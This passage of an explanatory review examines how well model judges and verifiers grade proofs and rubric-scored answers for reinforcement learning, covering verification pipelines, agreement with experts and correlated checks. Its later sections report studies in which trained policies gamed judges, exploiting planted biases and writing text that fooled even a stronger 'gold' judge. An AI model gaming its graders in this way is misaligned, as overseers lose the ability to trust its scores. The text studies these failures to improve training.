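If the verifier finds a fatal flaw, the prover receives a higher reward for reporting it than for calling the proof correct. But if the verifier misses the flaw, as in the second row, a prover that reports it receives 0.76, while one that calls the proof correct receives 1. The formula rewards agreement with the verifier, so it encourages accurate self-assessment only when the verifier is right.

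For each of the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs, checked every proof 64 times and repeatedly revised the best ones. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. Human experts then graded the highest-scoring proofs. The model fully solved 20 of 24 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition. It scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, where the best human score was 90.

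The proofs that solved a problem had passed all 64 checks, and on the other problems the model usually found real flaws in its own attempts. People graded these proofs, so the results are good evidence that the grader worked on competition mathematics, although 24 problems are too few to estimate a low error rate. A separate comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is weaker evidence because DeepSeek's own verifier assigned the scores.

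### Labels without people

As the prover improved, its mistakes became subtler and experts needed longer to find them. Shao and colleagues therefore automated the labelling of new proofs. The verifier analysed each proof n times. Whenever an analysis reported a flaw, the meta-verifier checked the report m times, and the analysis counted only if a majority of those checks confirmed it. The label then followed from these rules:

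- If at least k confirmed analyses gave the proof the lowest score that any analysis had given it, that score became the label.
- If no analysis found a flaw that the meta-verifier confirmed, the label was 1.
- Otherwise, the team discarded the proof or sent it to an expert.

This procedure replaced human labels entirely in the last two rounds of training. The paper's only evidence of its accuracy is a one-sentence statement that quality checks confirmed that the labels "aligned well with expert judgments", with no agreement rate given.

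The second rule is the riskiest. If the verifier can't detect a certain kind of flaw, proofs with that flaw get a label of 1, and the next verifier learns to accept them. More analyses by the same verifier won't reveal the mistake. Moya and colleagues identified this problem with any automated auditor, and it is why the missing agreement rate matters.

*ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method. Three models gave each proof a total of five judgments, and the team kept a proof only if all five agreed. People then checked samples from 30 batches, which differed in the source of the problems, the model that wrote the proofs, and how it wrote them. The team raised the required agreement with human verdicts from 75% to 90% over three rounds of checking.

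Twelve of the 30 batches (40%) failed. Although the models were unanimous, they were not reliable enough in these batches, and the team needed experts to identify them. Agreement in the other 18 averaged 94.3%, which is slightly inflated because the team had selected those batches for high agreement. The experts' checks took less than 100 hours, compared with an estimated 1,200 hours or more to label every proof by hand.

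### How closely do model judges match experts?

Dekoninck and colleagues compared model judges with experts on 292 proofs from the Open Proof Corpus, a collection of expert-graded competition proofs. GPT-5 matched the expert's verdict 89.3% of the time with one attempt and 90.8% with a majority vote of five. Two experts agreed on 90.4% of the proofs they both graded.

By the same calculation as for the experts, 90.8% agreement implies that GPT-5 is wrong on about 5% of proofs, or more if it misses the same flaws they do. The margin of error is about three points, so GPT-5 could be somewhat better or worse than a second expert.

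Training on expert labels also improved a much smaller, 8-billion-parameter judge from 71.3% to 88.1% with five votes, although its training proofs came from the same collection as the test proofs.

Three of the four models that both wrote and judged proofs were least accurate when judging their own. OpenAI's o3, for example, agreed with the experts on 76.9% of its own proofs and on 85% to 88% of those by three other models. This is a concern for systems such as DeepSeek-V4, in which the policy grades its own outputs.

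Partial credit is harder to judge. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 48 solutions to six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and had models grade them from 0 to 7. They used quadratic weighted kappa to measure agreement. It penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so mistaking a 1 for a 7 is penalised 36 times as heavily as mistaking a 6 for a 7.

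Two experts reached 0.76, while every model stayed below 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without them, the best model reached only 0.53. By contrast, GPT-5 had gained nothing from a reference solution on the pass-or-fail proofs. Graders of partial credit probably need the marking scheme more than the solution, since it lists how many points to deduct for each flaw. In a closer comparison of four models given both the solution and the scheme, three gave 1.4 to 2.2 points too many on average, and the fourth gave 0.7 too few.

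One remedy is to have the model justify every possible grade and then rate how fair each justification is, with more attempts for the closest candidates. With this method, Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the experts was 0.63, compared with about 0.45 for a majority vote of 16 attempts. The method still requires a reference solution and a marking scheme, which new research problems don't have.

University-level proofs show how differently models can err. Kong and colleagues tested judges on 888 proofs that experts had graded, with these results:

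| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.9% | 73.3% | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 0.34 |

The researchers selected proofs on which a model's repeated verdicts differed, so these judges would probably do better on ordinary proofs. Newer models may also do better on the selected proofs. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting was the strictest of the four. It rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it treated conventional omissions, equivalent formulations or harmless choices of notation as errors.

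It isn't clear how accurate a judge must be before it is safe to train on. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which judges with accuracy of 81% or less made the policy worse, while judges with 92% or more improved it. GPT-5's score on the competition proofs falls between the two. These thresholds come from only one experiment, though. A judge that is 81% accurate usually has a positive J, so the policy should still have improved if the judge's errors were random. Some of the errors were therefore probably exploitable.

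### Does it help to check eight times?

A verifier that misses a flaw once may find it on another attempt. Kong and colleagues ran their trained verifier eight times on each proof and accepted the proof only if all eight runs accepted it. In a single run, the verifier accepted 23.0% of invalid proofs and 81.4% of valid ones. If errors were independent across runs, all eight would accept about one in 130,000 invalid proofs (0.23⁸), but only 19% of valid ones (0.814⁸).

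| Passes that must all accept | Invalid proofs accepted | Valid proofs rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, measured | 23.0% | 18.6% | 0.58 |
| 2, if independent | 5.3% | 33.7% | 0.61 |
| 4, if independent | 0.3% | 56.1% | 0.44 |
| 8, if independent | 0.0008% | 80.7% | 0.19 |
| 8, measured | 15.0% | 20.6% | 0.64 |

Eight passes had about the same measured effect as 1.1 to 1.3 independent ones, because the same model usually reaches the same verdict on the same proof. The result would be similar if the verifier never noticed the flaw in 15% of invalid proofs, and each pass had about a 9% chance of missing the flaw in any of the others. Eight passes would then catch nearly all of the others, but no number of passes would catch the 15%.

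Correlation between the checks reduced the benefit of repeating them, but it also meant that fewer valid proofs were rejected. Eight independent checks would have rejected four-fifths of the valid proofs. Using different models doesn't fully remove the correlation. Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading judges together provided about as much information as two independent votes.

DeepSeek's meta-verifier addresses the rejections in another way. If each independent pass wrongly rejects 18.6% of valid proofs, but the meta-verifier confirms only one in ten of those rejections, each pass would then reject 1.9% of valid proofs. Eight passes together would reject 14% instead of 81%. However, the meta-verifier may also dismiss some real flaws.

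Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*, used the eight-pass rule to score models' solutions to textbook exercises. GPT-5.6 Luna compared each solution with a reference solution eight times, and the rule rejected the solution if any comparison reported an error. Mathematicians then graded 600 of the solutions and found that 8.7% of those the rule had accepted were wrong and 18.1% of those it had rejected were right.

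Fang and colleagues call these figures false acceptance and false rejection rates, but they are shares of the verdicts, and J requires shares of the wrong and right solutions. Given that the rule accepted 42.3% of all solutions, the figures imply that it accepted about 7% of wrong solutions and rejected about 21% of right ones, so J was about 0.71.

Many of the correct solutions that were rejected had failed by a single vote. When seven of the eight reviews found no error, people judged the solution correct 68.4% of the time. Accepting these solutions too would cut the share of correct solutions rejected from 21% to 10% and raise J to 0.78. But it would also raise the share of wrong solutions accepted from 7% to 12%, which may do more harm than good in training if the policy can learn to produce such wrong solutions.

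### Do long reasoning chains sway the judge?

Ordinary readers sometimes accept a wrong answer because the reasoning reads well, and model judges can make the same mistake. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had models judge answers to factual questions with and without the reasoning behind them. A small Qwen model wrote the answers, and only 23.2% were right. The table converts some of the results into error rates.

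| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, without → with reasoning | Right answers rejected, without → with reasoning | J, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% | 0.35 → 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% | 0.58 → 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% | 0.46 → 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% | 0.62 → 0.48 |

Of these four judges, only DeepSeek-V3.1 became better at telling right answers from wrong ones once it saw the reasoning. The weakest judge accepted nearly everything. Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can use reasoning as evidence, partly because Claude's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0%. But Claude's J, which measures how well a judge tells right answers from wrong ones, fell. When three-quarters of the answers are wrong, a judge can become more accurate just by rejecting more answers. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote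 the reasoning, every judge accepted more answers.

Acceptance also depended on how smoothly the text read. In a separate test, GPT-4o accepted 48.6% of answers with their original reasoning. It accepted 18.4% when the reasoning began with four true but irrelevant statements, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, and 39.2% when similar statements came at the end.

The judges in these tests had to give a verdict immediately, whereas DeepSeek's verifier writes an analysis first. A judge that works through the steps may be harder to sway, but this study doesn't test that.

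### Rubrics for medicine, science and writing

When a question has neither a proof to check nor a single right answer, a model judge can apply a rubric written for that prompt. As *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes, the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Suppose a user reports chest pain, and a rubric gives five points for telling them to call an ambulance, two for asking when the pain began and one for a well-organised answer. An answer that meets only the first and last criteria earns 6 of 8 points, or 0.75.

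This reward can fail in two ways. The judge might misapply a criterion, for example by crediting an answer for asking when the pain began even though it only mentions that timing matters. The rubric might also omit something important. If an answer includes a dangerous drug dose and no criterion covers it, even a perfect judge would give the answer full marks.

Judge errors can look modest before training. Gupta and Joshi compared a weak judge with a panel of leading models and found that it wrongly credited 10.3% of unmet criteria in medicine and 19.8% in science. It missed 6.8% of met criteria in medicine and 4.4% in science, so J, which is 1 minus the two error rates, was 0.83 and 0.76. On the harder half of a set of disputed criteria, J ranged from 0.11 to 0.70 across 18 judges.

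As training progressed, a growing share of the policy's extra reward came from the weak medical judge's mistakes. Among the criteria the judge newly credited, the share that the panel considered unmet rose from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a stronger judge.

But better judging didn't fix the rubric's flaws. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that judges with the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges without it preferred the model from before training. Gupta and Joshi report that judges without the rubric preferred the earlier model on 78.4% of prompts, even when the policy had been trained with the strong judge. These judges were also models and may have had biases, so an expert comparison of the same answers would be stronger evidence. Still, answers that meet more of the rubric's criteria don't seem to be better overall.

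Policies can also learn to fool the judge meant to detect reward hacking. Gupta and Joshi describe a creative writing study in which policies hacked judges of every size when the judges gave a verdict without reasoning. Training with judges that reasoned first appeared to work much better, and the resulting policy had a win rate of 89.6% on a creative-writing benchmark. But that policy had learned to write text that also fooled the stronger "gold" judge the researchers used to measure true quality.

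Policies do not always learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed that plants known biases in a judge to study when training exploits them. Gupta and Joshi report experiments with eight planted biases, in which policies exploited six after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. Biases less related to the task took longer to exploit. A short training run could therefore make a flawed judge look safe.

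Some remedies change how training uses the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* removes random criteria at each step and scores all the outputs for a prompt on the remaining criteria. A policy that opens every answer with a tidy summary gets no extra reward for it when the criterion about organisation is removed. This weakens the incentive to use such templates, but it can't penalise an answer for recommending a dangerous dose if no criterion covers that error.

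Fixing that requires a better rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair the rubric's defects before training begins, and its approach can be combined with dropout. Reference answers also seem to help the model or person writing the rubric. Gupta and Joshi report that policies trained on rubrics written this way scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, compared with 32.0 for policies trained on rubrics written without reference answers.
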